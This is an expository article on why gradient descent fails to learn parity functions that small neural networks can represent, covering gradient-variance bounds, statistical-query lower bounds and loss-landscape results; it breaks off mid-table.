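# Functions that neural networks can represent but gradient descent fails to learn

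## Representing a function, fitting examples and learning the rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. A network may be unable to do a task because no setting of its weights computes the required function, or because a suitable setting exists, sometimes a very simple one, but the usual training method, gradient descent, does not find it. Computer scientists have studied this second kind of failure extensively, through theory and experiments.

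The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones in some subset of a string of bits is odd. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made it a central case in their book on perceptrons, the simple networks of the 1960s. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, count that book among the main causes of the scepticism about neural networks in the 1970s. The complaint then was largely about what such networks could compute, and adding a layer of intermediate units removes that limitation. The remaining difficulty is training, which matters beyond parity because some arguments about the risks of advanced AI treat training as a process that returns the best solution to a stated objective. The best solution for parity can be written down in a few lines, but gradient descent ordinarily does not find it.

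### Networks, loss and gradient descent

The simplest network that matters here has one hidden layer. It takes n input numbers. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (which also counts as one of the weights), and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

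N(x) = u₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + uₘ ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ)

The number m of hidden units is the network's width. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one hidden layer into the next.

An example consists of an input and its correct label. A loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the label, for instance as the squared difference. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and the population loss is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Practitioners can't compute the population loss exactly from a finite sample, so they estimate it on a held-out test set. Learning the rule behind the labels means reaching a low population loss.

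Gradient descent starts from some setting of the weights, usually a random one, and repeats a single kind of step. It computes the gradient, which lists for each weight how fast the loss rises when that weight alone increases a little, and then moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss at the old weights)

Here η is the step size. Full gradient descent averages the gradient over all the training examples or, in much theoretical work, over every input the source could produce. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this average at each step from one example or a small batch. The batches may be fresh each time or come from a fixed training set that the algorithm goes through repeatedly. One pass through the set is an epoch.

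### Parity, and a small network that computes it

A parity function on n-bit strings depends on a fixed subset S of the positions. It gives 1 if the number of ones at those positions is odd and 0 if it is even. With n = 4 and S = {1, 3}, the string 1000 has label 1 and 1010 has label 0. The string 0101 also has label 0, because bits 2 and 4 do not count. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, describe the subset by a string c that has a 1 at each relevant position and a 0 elsewhere. The label of x is then the remainder when c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ is divided by 2. Other papers, including Shoshani and Shamir's *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), write the bit values 0 and 1 as +1 and −1. Parity is then the product of the relevant bits, but the function is the same.

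In the learning problem, S is a secret subset of the n positions, and the learner gets random strings with their labels. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets. In sparse parity, S contains only k positions, with k much smaller than n.

Knowing only part of S does not help predict the label. Suppose a guess includes every relevant position except one. On random strings, the missing bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it flips the label whenever it is 1, so the guess is right only half the time. This is why any method that relies on gradual improvement has trouble.

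A network that computes parity is nevertheless easy to write down. Suppose three bits are relevant, and let s be the number of ones among them. The network must turn s = 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 1, 0, 1, and three hidden units are enough:

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

| s | ReLU(s) | −2 ReLU(s − 1) | +2 ReLU(s − 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
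| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

The graph of the sum is a zigzag. It climbs with slope 1, the next unit bends it down to slope −1, and the one after that bends it up again. For k relevant bits, the pattern continues with the terms −2 ReLU(s − 3), +2 ReLU(s − 4) and so on up to the term in ReLU(s − k + 1), which makes k units in all, or n if every bit is relevant. Each unit computes s by putting weight 1 on the relevant bits and weight 0 on the others. Only these first-layer weights depend on which bits S contains, so the rest of the network is the same for every subset of the same size.

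One published version, in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017), uses units in groups of three, with output weights 1, −2 and 1. Each group makes a bump that equals one half at one even value of s and zero at every other whole number, so covering every even value takes a little over 3n/2 units. Shoshani and Shamir's network has k + 1 units, and they show that its weight vector has length at most 6k^(3/2). Distance alone therefore does not put the solution out of reach of training.

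Abbe and Sandon point out that a network of size on the order of T² can express any Boolean function that a computer can compute in T steps, so parity is not unusual in having a small network that represents it. Asking whether some starting network can "learn" a function that the network's designer already knows therefore makes little sense, since the designer could write the function into the starting weights. The question is meaningful when the designer does not know which subset of the input bits determines the parity, or when the starting weights are random and so independent of that subset.

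### Recovering the subset with linear algebra

If the labels are correct, a few minutes with pencil and paper will find a hidden subset of four bits. Suppose the examples are 1000 with label 1, 0110 with label 1, 0010 with label 1, and 0001 with label 0. Each of them is a linear equation, modulo 2, in the four unknown digits of c:

- 1000 gives c₁ = 1
- 0110 gives c₂ + c₃ = 1
- 0010 gives c₃ = 1
- 0001 gives c₄ = 0

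Substituting c₃ = 1 into the equation for 0110 gives c₂ = 0, so c is 1010 and the relevant bits are 1 and 3.

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together to remove unknowns one at a time, does the same for any n, in a number of steps that grows roughly as n³. Equivalently, as Blum and colleagues describe, if a new string is the sum modulo 2 of earlier strings, its label is the sum modulo 2 of their labels. The string 1011 is 1000 + 0010 + 0001, so its label must be 1 + 1 + 0 = 0. This matches the rule, since both relevant bits of 1011 are ones and sum to 0 modulo 2.

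Four equations settled four unknowns because none of the example strings was a sum of the others. Random strings sometimes are, so a learner needs a few more than n of them. Any wrong subset agrees with the right one on exactly half of all strings, so it fits m random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong subsets, so the expected number that fit all m examples is below 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ. With n + 10 examples, the chance that any wrong subset fits them all is under one in a thousand. For n = 100, that means 110 examples and about a million elementary steps to find the right subset among about 10³⁰. This assumes correct labels. According to *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021), the problem seems to become intractable with just a little random error in the labels.

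### Three questions behind "can it learn this?"

Parity illustrates the difference between three questions that people often combine when they ask what a network "can learn". The first is whether the network can compute the function for some setting of its weights. The second is whether the examples determine the function, so that no other function under consideration fits them. The third is whether a given algorithm can find the function in reasonable time. Learning theorists call the corresponding shortfalls approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Abbe and Sandon attribute the general difficulty with neural networks to optimisation. Networks of moderate size can express any efficiently computable function, and the number of examples they require grows only polynomially with their size. But finding the network that best fits the examples is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm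 does it efficiently in every case.

A network of width n can compute parity over n bits, and slightly more than n examples determine the function. Gaussian elimination finds it, but gradient descent from an ordinary random start does not once n is moderately large. However, Abbe and Sandon constructed a very unusual starting network from which SGD, taking one example at a time, does learn parities.

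Whether examples determine a function depends on which functions are being considered. Only one of the 16 parity functions on four bits (counting the one with an empty subset) fits the four examples above. But there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 Boolean functions on four bits, and 2¹² = 4,096 of them fit, because the examples leave the output free on twelve of the 16 inputs.

Elimination considers only parities because its user restricts it to them in advance, while a general-purpose network has to consider everything. This difference can't fully explain why elimination succeeds where gradient descent fails. Abbe and Sandon's negative theorem covers full gradient descent with a tiny amount of noise on any polynomial-size starting network, including one whose designer knows that the target is a parity but not which subset of the inputs it uses.

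In sparse parity, elimination can miss the answer even when the examples determine it. Suppose n = 1,000 and at most three bits are relevant. About 167 million subsets qualify, and by the same count as before, forty random examples will almost certainly rule out all but one. Elimination on forty equations may still return a different subset because, as *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* notes, it can produce a consistent subset with as many positions as there are equations. The usual remedy is to collect about n examples. The same paper gives a polynomial-time method that needs on the order of n^(1−1/k) log n examples when at most k bits are relevant. That is fewer than n when n is large, but still far more than the number that determines the answer.

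### Three ways for training to go wrong

People who report that a network "failed to learn" some function may mean quite different things.

In one kind of failure, the loss on fresh examples never falls. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of width 10n to predict a randomly chosen parity on uniformly random strings of n bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps dropped as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. That network had 300 hidden units, although 30 are enough to represent the parity, and Gaussian elimination could have found it from about forty examples. When every batch is fresh, the network cannot memorise examples and the training loss estimates the population loss, so the training loss stays flat too. Training fails because the gradient carries almost no information about which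 subset of the bits determines the parity.

In another kind of failure, the training loss goes to zero but the network does not learn the rule. Abbe and Sandon made images out of a 13 × 13 grid, coloured each of the 169 squares black with probability 1/2, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on 1,000 such images by SGD, for up to 80 epochs. The network fitted the training set but did no better than random guessing on 1,000 test images. The training set contained enough information to identify the rule, since 1,000 examples are several times more than a learner needs if it treats each square as a bit and considers only parities. Abbe and Sandon remark that they do not expect fresh samples to behave differently from a fixed training set, and this seems right for test accuracy. But the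 training loss, which falls to zero when the images repeat, would stay flat if they did not.

Learning can also fail because of the objective. Suppose the intended rule is the parity of bits 1 and 3, but the data source only produces strings in which bit 3 is 0. The rule "copy bit 1" then has zero training loss and zero population loss, as does the parity. Returning this rule is not a failure of the optimiser, because the objective does not favour the parity, and the two rules differ only on strings where bit 3 is 1. A stronger optimiser would help if the loss stayed high, but with a flawed objective it would only reach the unintended rule sooner.

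### Why a global minimum of the training loss is not the rule

A network with zero training loss is at a global minimum of the training loss, because a squared loss cannot go below zero. Reaching that minimum is fairly easy for large networks. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2016 that gradient-based training could fit even random labels with zero training error, a finding that *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2019) takes as a starting point. Random labels follow no rule, so a network that fits them has memorized them.

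Theorists have since proved that gradient descent reliably fits the training examples under certain conditions. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) proves this for networks with one very wide hidden layer. If no two training inputs are parallel as vectors, gradient descent from a random start brings the training loss below any ε > 0 in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). The labels need not follow any pattern. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves a similar result for deep networks, but notes that it does not address the test loss and requires unrealistically large widths. Chen (2025), in *Zero loss guarantees and explicit minimizers for generic overparametrized Deep Learning networks*, writes down zero-loss weights for generic training data without any training.

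These theorems are consistent with the hardness of parity because they concern the training loss, not the population loss. In the image experiment there were 2¹⁶⁹ possible images, about 7 × 10⁵⁰, and the training loss depended on the network's answers for only 1,000 of them. The true parity has zero training loss, but so does every function that agrees with it on those 1,000 images, whatever it does on the rest. There are so many such functions that one chosen at random would almost certainly not be the true parity. The network's 128-unit layers, with 32,768 weights between the hidden layers alone, could represent a great many of them. Finding a global minimum of the training loss therefore doesn't determine the population loss.

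Large networks that can memorise random labels also generalise well when the labels are real, for instance on photographs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a measure, computed from the data, that differs greatly between true and random labels on two standard image collections. So gradient descent often finds, among the many global minima, one that generalises well, although with parity on many bits it finds one that generalises poorly.

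Network size also affects whether fitting the examples means learning the rule. If a network were only just large enough to compute parity, and there were far more examples than weights, any weights that fit every example would have to come close to the rule. But finding the best fit in a network of restricted size is NP-hard in general. Extra width makes zero training loss easy to reach, but it also adds minima that fit the examples without learning the rule.

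### Local and global search

Gradient descent is a local search, meaning that it improves a current candidate through small changes and uses only information from near that candidate, here the slope of the loss at the current weights. A global search compares candidates across the whole space and returns the best. Blum and colleagues describe a global search for parity that draws on the order of n labelled examples, checks all 2ⁿ parity functions and keeps the one with the fewest errors. This works, but no computer could finish it for n = 100. When the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination returns the same answer with far less computation, because parity is linear modulo 2 and the candidates need not be checked one by one.

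The result of a search also depends on which loss it minimises. An ideal global search over the weights of a wide network could return the parity or any of the memorising solutions if it minimised the training loss, because they all minimise it equally well. If it minimised the population loss over all strings, it would have to return the parity, because any other function makes mistakes on some strings. Gradient descent fails to find the parity even when it uses the exact population loss with only a trace of noise added to its steps.

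Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see deep learning's reliance on local properties of the loss, when the objective is global, as one of its main weaknesses. For parity, the slope of the loss at almost any point is nearly the same whichever subset is the right one. The failures they studied did not seem to be caused by the search getting trapped in a valley that is not the deepest one, which is how people usually picture local search failing, or by a large number of saddle points (places where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall in some direction).

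## Why the gradient carries almost no information about a hidden parity

Gradient descent can find the hidden subset only if the gradient differs from one subset to another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that for parity on uniformly random strings it hardly differs. Their theorem covers any family of uncorrelated targets, meaning that the product of two different targets averages to zero over the inputs. At any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient over a random choice of target is at most G²/M, where M is the number of targets and G measures the gradient's overall scale. There are 2ⁿ parities on n bits, so for parity the variance is at most G²/2ⁿ. The theorem applies to networks of any size or design whose output is differentiable in the weights.

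### The part of the gradient that depends on the subset

Let the label h(x) be +1 if the number of relevant ones in x is even and −1 if it is odd. Let N(x) be the network's output, and take the squared loss ½(N(x) − h(x))². For each string x, let g(x) list how fast the output changes when each weight increases. By the chain rule, the gradient of the population loss is

average of (N(x) − h(x)) g(x) = [average of N(x) g(x)] − [average of h(x) g(x)]

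with the averages taken over all strings. The hidden subset plays no part in the first bracket, which anyone could compute without seeing a single label. Whatever the gradient reveals about the subset is in the second bracket, the "signal". For each weight, it is the correlation between the label and that weight's entry in g.

The theorem also covers classification losses that depend only on the product of the output and the label and have a slope of at most 1, such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − h(x)N(x)). The gradient of the hinge loss also splits into a part that does not depend on the label and a part that is the product of the label, g(x) and a factor between −1 and 1, so the same argument applies.

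### Why the signal is tiny for almost every subset

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their product is the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets. Since the subsets differ, there is at least one such bit, so the product is +1 on half of all strings and −1 on the other half. The 2ⁿ parities are therefore mutually perpendicular when treated as vectors.

By Bessel's inequality, the squares of a fixed function's correlations with a set of mutually uncorrelated functions, each with mean square at most 1, add up to no more than the fixed function's mean square. For example, the function that equals 1 on the string 11 and 0 on 00, 01 and 10 has a mean square of ¼. Its correlation with each of the four parities on two bits is either ¼ or −¼, and the four squares, each 1/16, add up to exactly ¼. A function can therefore correlate strongly with only a few parities,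 though it can correlate weakly with many.

Each entry of g(x) is a fixed function of x, so Bessel's inequality applies to it. Adding the resulting bounds over all the weights shows that the squared length of the signal, summed over all 2ⁿ possible subsets, is at most G², the mean squared length of g(x). The average over subsets is therefore at most G²/2ⁿ. This average is the mean squared distance of the gradient from the first bracket, which is the same vector for every subset. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean gradient, which is the smallest such average for any fixed vector, so it is also at most G²/2ⁿ.

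Because the sum over subsets is bounded, at most 10,000 subsets can have a signal longer than one per cent of G at any one setting of the weights, however many bits there are. With 30 bits, that is 10,000 out of about a billion. For all the other subsets, the gradient is the same vector to within one per cent of G.

The theorem bounds an average, so a particular parity may still be easy for a particular network. The usual example is the parity of all the bits. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory, can learn this parity when the string is short enough. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained one with 16 units that computed it perfectly on uniformly random strings of 20 bits. The design helps because the network applies the same update to every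 symbol, so it only has to learn to flip its memory at each 1.

### The signal compared with batch noise and rounding

The typical length of the signal is the square root of its average squared length, so it is at most 2^(−n/2) times G. When SGD averages over a batch of B random examples, the error in its gradient estimate is roughly G/√B. For the error to be as small as the signal, B has to be about 2ⁿ, the number of different strings.

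| Bits | Signal as a fraction of G, at most | Batch size that brings the noise down to that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in 100 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 30 | 3 in 100,000 | about 1 billion |
| 50 | 3 in 100 million | about 10¹⁵ |

With 30 bits and a batch of 1,000 examples, the noise in the gradient is about a thousand times as large as the signal. The noise partly cancels over many steps if the weights barely move, but by this rough estimate, learning a hidden parity on n bits still takes around 2ⁿ examples in total.

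Computers also round results. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format that keeps 24 significant binary digits, rounding can change a result by up to 6 parts in 100 million. The signal at 50 bits is about half that, so rounding could erase it even if every batch contained all the strings. At 30 bits the signal is about 500 times the rounding error.

Batch noise is therefore the more likely cause of the failure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw at around 30 bits in their parity experiment, which used the hinge loss. A wider network does not make the signal easier to detect, because the bound depends on width only through G, and the noise also grows with G. In a related experiment on the parity of several image labels, the same researchers estimated the signal-to-noise ratio directly. With three or more images, it was so small that noise and rounding could hide the signal completely.

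If each gradient step is nearly the same for every subset, the weights follow nearly the same path, and the final network hardly depends on which subset produced the labels. Theorists make this precise with statistical queries, which are requests for averages that are answered only to within a fixed error.

### Periodic targets, nearly independent labels and special inputs

Parity is a special case of a wave, since the label is cos(πs), where s is the number of relevant bits equal to 1. The label alternates between +1 and −1 as s increases. Shamir proved a similar bound in 2016 for targets of the form ψ(v·x), where ψ is a fixed periodic function and v is a hidden vector of known length r. The inputs are real numbers from a smooth distribution, such as a Gaussian with enough spread in every direction. Under the squared loss, the variance of the gradient over the choice of v shrinks exponentially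 as the dimension and r both grow. A large r makes the target oscillate many times across the range of the inputs, and these oscillations cancel when the gradient averages over the inputs.

Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, derives a more general bound by looking at pairs of inputs. A family of targets is pairwise independent if a randomly chosen target gives statistically independent labels to any two different inputs. Parities come very close to this, because a parity over a random subset of bits gives independent labels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, to any two different strings that each contain at least one 1.

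The variance of the gradient across targets is an average over pairs of inputs. A pair contributes only if its two labels vary together as the target varies. Under pairwise independence, this happens only when both inputs in the pair are the same, so the gradient depends little on the target when repeated inputs are rare.

Takhanov's bound is a sum of two terms, multiplied by factors that depend on the network and the loss. The first measures how far the family is from pairwise independence. The second is the square root of the probability that two random inputs coincide, which he expresses in terms of collision entropy. For uniform strings of n bits, the second term is 2^(−n/2), so this bound on the variance is weaker than the 2⁻ⁿ bound in the 2017 theorem. But it covers many more losses and families of targets.

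One of these families is Learning with Errors, which recent encryption standards rely on. Each label is a secret weighted sum of the inputs, reduced modulo a number q, with a small random error added. With q = 2 and no error, this is parity. Takhanov estimates the variance at around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ for uniform inputs at the sizes used in practice.

The bound is much looser when the inputs come from a small set, because the same input then comes up repeatedly. If each input coordinate is a whole number from 0 to a − 1, with a smaller than q, the estimate rises from about q^(1−n/2) to about q·a^(−n/2). A looser upper bound allows the gradient to be informative but does not guarantee it. Takhanov's experiments with secrets that are mostly zeros support the idea that the gradient can be informative for such inputs, and recent attacks on Learning with Errors that use neural networks begin by converting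 the data into inputs of this kind. In the extreme case for parity, every input string has a single 1. Each label then shows whether that one bit is relevant, so the n possible strings together reveal the whole subset.

Zhou and Riis describe an earlier test that supports the same conclusion. An LSTM failed to learn the parity of all the bits from 100,000 random strings of length 50, but succeeded with the same number of strings whose lengths varied at random between 1 and 50. Two random strings are identical about once in 2,500 pairs when lengths vary, because very short strings recur often, but only about once in 10¹⁵ pairs when every string has length 50. The variance bounds do not strictly apply, because the target was a single known function, but the test shows how much learning can depend on the choice of inputs.

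### Bad local minima or flat ground

Training can stall at a bad local minimum, or in a nearly flat region where the loss still decreases in some direction but the gradient is too small to follow. When training failed on a task that combined image recognition with a simple Boolean formula, Gülçehre and Bengio attributed the failure to local minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their image task and concluded that the gradients were uninformative and noisy. The 2017 theorem limits how much the gradient depends on the target but leaves open whether the loss has bad minima. It therefore does not imply that training gets trapped in local optima, which is how Zhou and Riis summarise it.

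Bessel's inequality does show what the loss looks like for most subsets. The squared loss expands into

½ × [average of N(x)²] − [average of h(x)N(x)] + ½

and only the middle term involves the target. By the same argument as before, its typical size is at most 2^(−n/2) times the root mean square of the output. Over most of the weight space, then, the loss is nearly the same for every subset. Each subset has its own low region around the weights that compute its parity, in a different place from the others. Away from those regions, the loss falls as the output shrinks towards 0, halfway between the two labels. Gradient descent on the population loss therefore tends towards a network that gives the same uncommitted answer to every string.

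For ordinary networks, it is hard to prove whether the point where gradient descent stalls is a minimum. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, settle the question for a simpler model, the tree tensor network. For n input bits, where n is a power of two, this network has n − 1 nodes arranged in a binary tree. The bottom nodes read two bits each, and every other node combines the results of the two nodes below it. Each bit or intermediate result is a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for 0 and (0, 1) for 1. Each node has a table of eight trainable numbers, two for each combination of its two inputs, and the right table makes it output 1 exactly when its inputs differ. With that table at every node, the tree computes the parity of all n bits. Other tables give the parities of smaller subsets, so the network can represent targets that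 gradient descent cannot learn in a polynomial number of steps.

Furman and colleagues' main theorem is that any minimum-norm setting of the weights that is a local minimum of the population loss is also a global minimum, with zero loss. A setting has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. The theorem also assumes squared loss, a tree that can represent the target exactly, and a network without loops. They give counterexamples or cite known results to show that bad local minima can appear when any of these conditions fails. In their own example, a small tree without minimum norm has learned two of the target's three components, and any small move towards the third adds errors elsewhere that outweigh the gain.

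The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it may seem. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, stays in the set of minimum-norm settings if it starts there. If it starts elsewhere, a penalty on the squared weights moves it towards that set exponentially fast. Even without the condition, every imperfect setting has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises, although the loss may stay constant for a long stretch first.

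Bad minima therefore cannot explain why parity is hard for these networks, at least at minimum-norm settings. Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from very flat saddle points. They examine the setting in which every number in every table is ½, where the network gives the answers 0 and 1 the same value, ½, on every string. This is the uncommitted output described above. At an ordinary saddle point, moving a short distance d in the best direction lowers the loss by an amount proportional to d². They prove that at this setting the reduction is at most a constant times d^(n/2+1). They conjecture that the true exponent is n − 1, and numerical checks with 4 and 8 bits agree.

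Their algebra gives the exact loss along the straight line from this point to the solution. When every table has moved a fraction t of the way, the loss is (1 − t^(n−1))² times its starting value. With 32 bits, the loss has fallen by about one part in a billion halfway along the line, and by only 7.5 per cent nine tenths of the way along. The loss never rises along the line, but it barely falls until all 31 tables are nearly right. If gradient flow starts a fraction t of the way along this line, the time it needs to leave the neighbourhood of the saddle grows roughly as (1/t)^(n−3).

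The saddle-point result covers only one point and one target, the parity of all the bits, and Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from a typical start passes near that point. The result is also about tree tensor networks, used as a stand-in for ordinary networks, some of which do have bad local minima. With ordinary networks too, gradient descent can fail to learn a family of functions even when the loss has no bad minimum-norm local minima. This fits the 2017 bound, which limits the information in the gradient whatever the network's design.

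## Statistical queries and the lower bound for parity

A method that follows averaged gradients uses each example only as part of an average. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) defines a model of learning with this restriction and proves that no learner in the model can learn parity with a reasonable number of averages.

### Learning from averages alone

In Kearns's model, the learner gets information about the data only through statistical queries and sees no examples. For each query, it picks a function q of an input and its label, together with a tolerance t, and an oracle returns a number within t of the average of q over the distribution of examples. The oracle may return any number in that range, so the learner can't count on errors cancelling out. In Kearns's version, q only takes the values 0 and 1, so the average is the probability of an event,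 such as "bit 3 is 0 and the label is +1". Most later work lets q take any value between −1 and 1.

Anyone who has examples can simulate the oracle by averaging q over a random sample. An error of about t takes roughly 1/t² examples, so a tolerance of 0.001 takes about a million. Kearns counts a learner as efficient only if the number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the tolerances shrink no faster than one over a polynomial. Without the limit on tolerance, a learner could request answers so precise that estimating them would take exponentially many examples.

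Many rules are easy to learn this way. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 50 bits and the label is +1 exactly when three unknown bits are all 1. For each bit, the learner asks for the probability that the bit is 0 and the label is +1. For a relevant bit, the true answer is 0. For an irrelevant bit, it is 1/16, because the label is +1 one time in eight and the bit is 0 in half of those cases. Fifty queries with a tolerance of 0.03 are therefore enough to find the three bits. If the label is the parity of the three bits instead, the true answer to all fifty queries is 1/4, so the learner learns nothing about which bits matter.

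### Kearns's original purpose: noisy labels

Kearns wanted a general way to build learning algorithms that survive wrong labels. Suppose each label comes out wrong with probability η, whatever the input, and the learner wants to know how often a candidate rule agrees with the true labels. If the true rate is P, the rate of agreement with the noisy labels is

(1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = η + (1 − 2η)P

With η = 0.1 and P = 0.8, the learner observes 0.74 and recovers P as (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8. For a general query, Kearns divides the inputs by whether the value of q depends on the label. Noise distorts only the part that depends on the label, and the learner can estimate every other term in the correction from noisy examples too. The correction multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − 2η), so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, or 25 times as many when 40 per cent of the labels are wrong.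 A learner that does not know η can try a grid of guesses and keep the rule that agrees best with the noisy examples.

Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can therefore also be learned efficiently from noisy labels. Kearns found that practically every class known at the time to be efficiently learnable could be learned efficiently from statistical queries. The notable exception was parity, for which nobody had an efficient noise-tolerant algorithm. Gaussian elimination adds examples together, so one wrong label spreads through the sums.

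### A gradient is a list of queries

Each entry of the gradient of the population loss is the average of a function of an example and its label. Dividing that function by its largest absolute value scales it to between −1 and 1, and the tolerance then represents rounding or added noise. One step of gradient descent on a network with p weights therefore makes p queries, and T steps make pT.

The rest of the training procedure only processes the answers to the queries. Momentum, adaptive step sizes for each weight and early stopping all use past gradients, and second derivatives of the loss are themselves averages. Furman and colleagues call it standard to treat gradient descent as a statistical-query algorithm. This description best fits training on the full population. Whether it fits ordinary SGD depends on batch size and numerical precision.

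### The proof for parity

With labels of +1 and −1, any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

q(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), where a(x) = ½(q(x, +1) + q(x, −1)) and b(x) = ½(q(x, +1) − q(x, −1))

The average of a(x) is the same for every target, and a learner who knows the input distribution can compute it without a query. Only the average of h(x)b(x), the correlation between the label and b, depends on the hidden subset. In the query about bit 3 above, a and b both equal ½ when bit 3 is 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of a is ¼. The correlation is ¼ if the hidden subset is empty or contains only bit 3, and exactly 0 for every other subset.

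Bessel's inequality, which bounded the gradient signal, also bounds the correlations between b and the parities. The squares of b's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most its mean square, which is at most 1. For the query about bit 3, the sum is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which equals the mean square. Therefore at most 1/t² parities can have a correlation with b larger than t in absolute value. For all the others, the oracle can return the average of a, the exact answer for zero correlation, and stay within its tolerance.

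If the oracle gives this answer every time, each query rules out at most 1/t² subsets. Basing queries on earlier answers does not help the learner, because it could have computed those answers itself. After Q queries, at least 2ⁿ − Q/t² subsets remain possible.

The learner must finally commit to a predictor. One that is right on 51 per cent of strings has a correlation of 0.02 with the target, and by the same inequality no predictor can have that with more than 1/0.02² = 2,500 parities. A learner that guarantees 51 per cent whatever the subset must therefore have narrowed the field to 2,500, so

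Q ≥ t² × (2ⁿ − 2,500)

Fifty bits have about 10¹⁵ subsets. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query excludes at most a million of them, so the learner needs about a billion queries.

| Bits | Possible subsets | Queries needed at tolerance 0.001 | Queries needed at tolerance 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | about 1,100 | at least 1 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 billion | about 1,100 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

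A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries needed, but answering a query to within 0.000001 takes about 10¹² random examples.

A gradient step makes one query per weight, so a network with a million weights makes a billion queries in a thousand steps. At 50 bits, the query count alone therefore does not rule out learning parity in that time. But learning it that fast would require every entry of every gradient to correlate noticeably with a million subsets that no other entry had covered, and nothing in an ordinary network ensures this. At 100 bits, the same network would need more than 10¹⁸ steps, or about 40 million years at a thousand steps per second.

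The argument also applies when the subset is chosen at random, the case Kearns treated. He calculated that the true answer to a 0-or-1 query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺² across the parities, so a random parity is very likely to be consistent with a polynomial number of uninformative answers. By the count above, a learner that makes a million queries at tolerance 0.001 on 50 bits has less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching 51 per cent accuracy.

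Because of its tolerance, a statistical query oracle can give less helpful answers than real data would. In *New Lower Bounds for Statistical Query Learning* (2002), Yang proved a lower bound for an "honest" oracle, whose answers are less adversarial. If a class contains d functions with nearly the same correlation between every pair, the running time is still at least on the order of d/log d. For parity, that is on the order of 2ⁿ/n.

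### Statistical-query dimension

The proof used only the fact that there are many parities and they are uncorrelated. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994) showed in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* that the number of nearly uncorrelated functions in a class determines, up to polynomial factors, how many queries weak learning takes. Weak learning means learning to do better than chance by a margin that is not vanishingly small. The statistical-query dimension, or SQ dimension, of a class is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations all lie between −1/d and 1/d. It also depends on the input distribution.

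Szörényi (2009) gives a short proof of the lower bound in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*. The proof starts with d such functions and a query function b, and defines A as the number of these functions whose correlation with b is at least t.

1. The sum of these A functions has a correlation of at least At with b.
2. Because the functions are nearly uncorrelated, the mean square of their sum is at most A + A²/d.
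3. The correlation of b with any function is at most that function's root mean square, so A²t² ≤ A + A²/d, which gives A ≤ d/(dt² − 1).

The same limit holds for correlations of −t or below. Each answer of "no correlation" therefore excludes at most 2d/(dt² − 1) functions, and the learner needs at least (dt² − 1)/2 queries. For parity this is half the number found above, because this argument allows small correlations between the functions.

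Conversely, a class with a small dimension d can be weakly learned. Given a largest possible set of d nearly uncorrelated functions from the class, every function in the class must correlate with at least one of them by about 1/d or more, since otherwise it could be added to the set. A learner can therefore find a function that correlates with the target by querying all d of them with a tolerance of 1/(3d).

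The dimension of the class of all parities under uniform inputs is 2ⁿ, the largest it could be, because every pair has a correlation of exactly zero. For parities over exactly k bits, it is the number of ways to choose k positions from n. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.01, where each query excludes at most 10,000 candidates, the bounds are:

| Relevant bits | SQ dimension | Queries needed for 51% accuracy |
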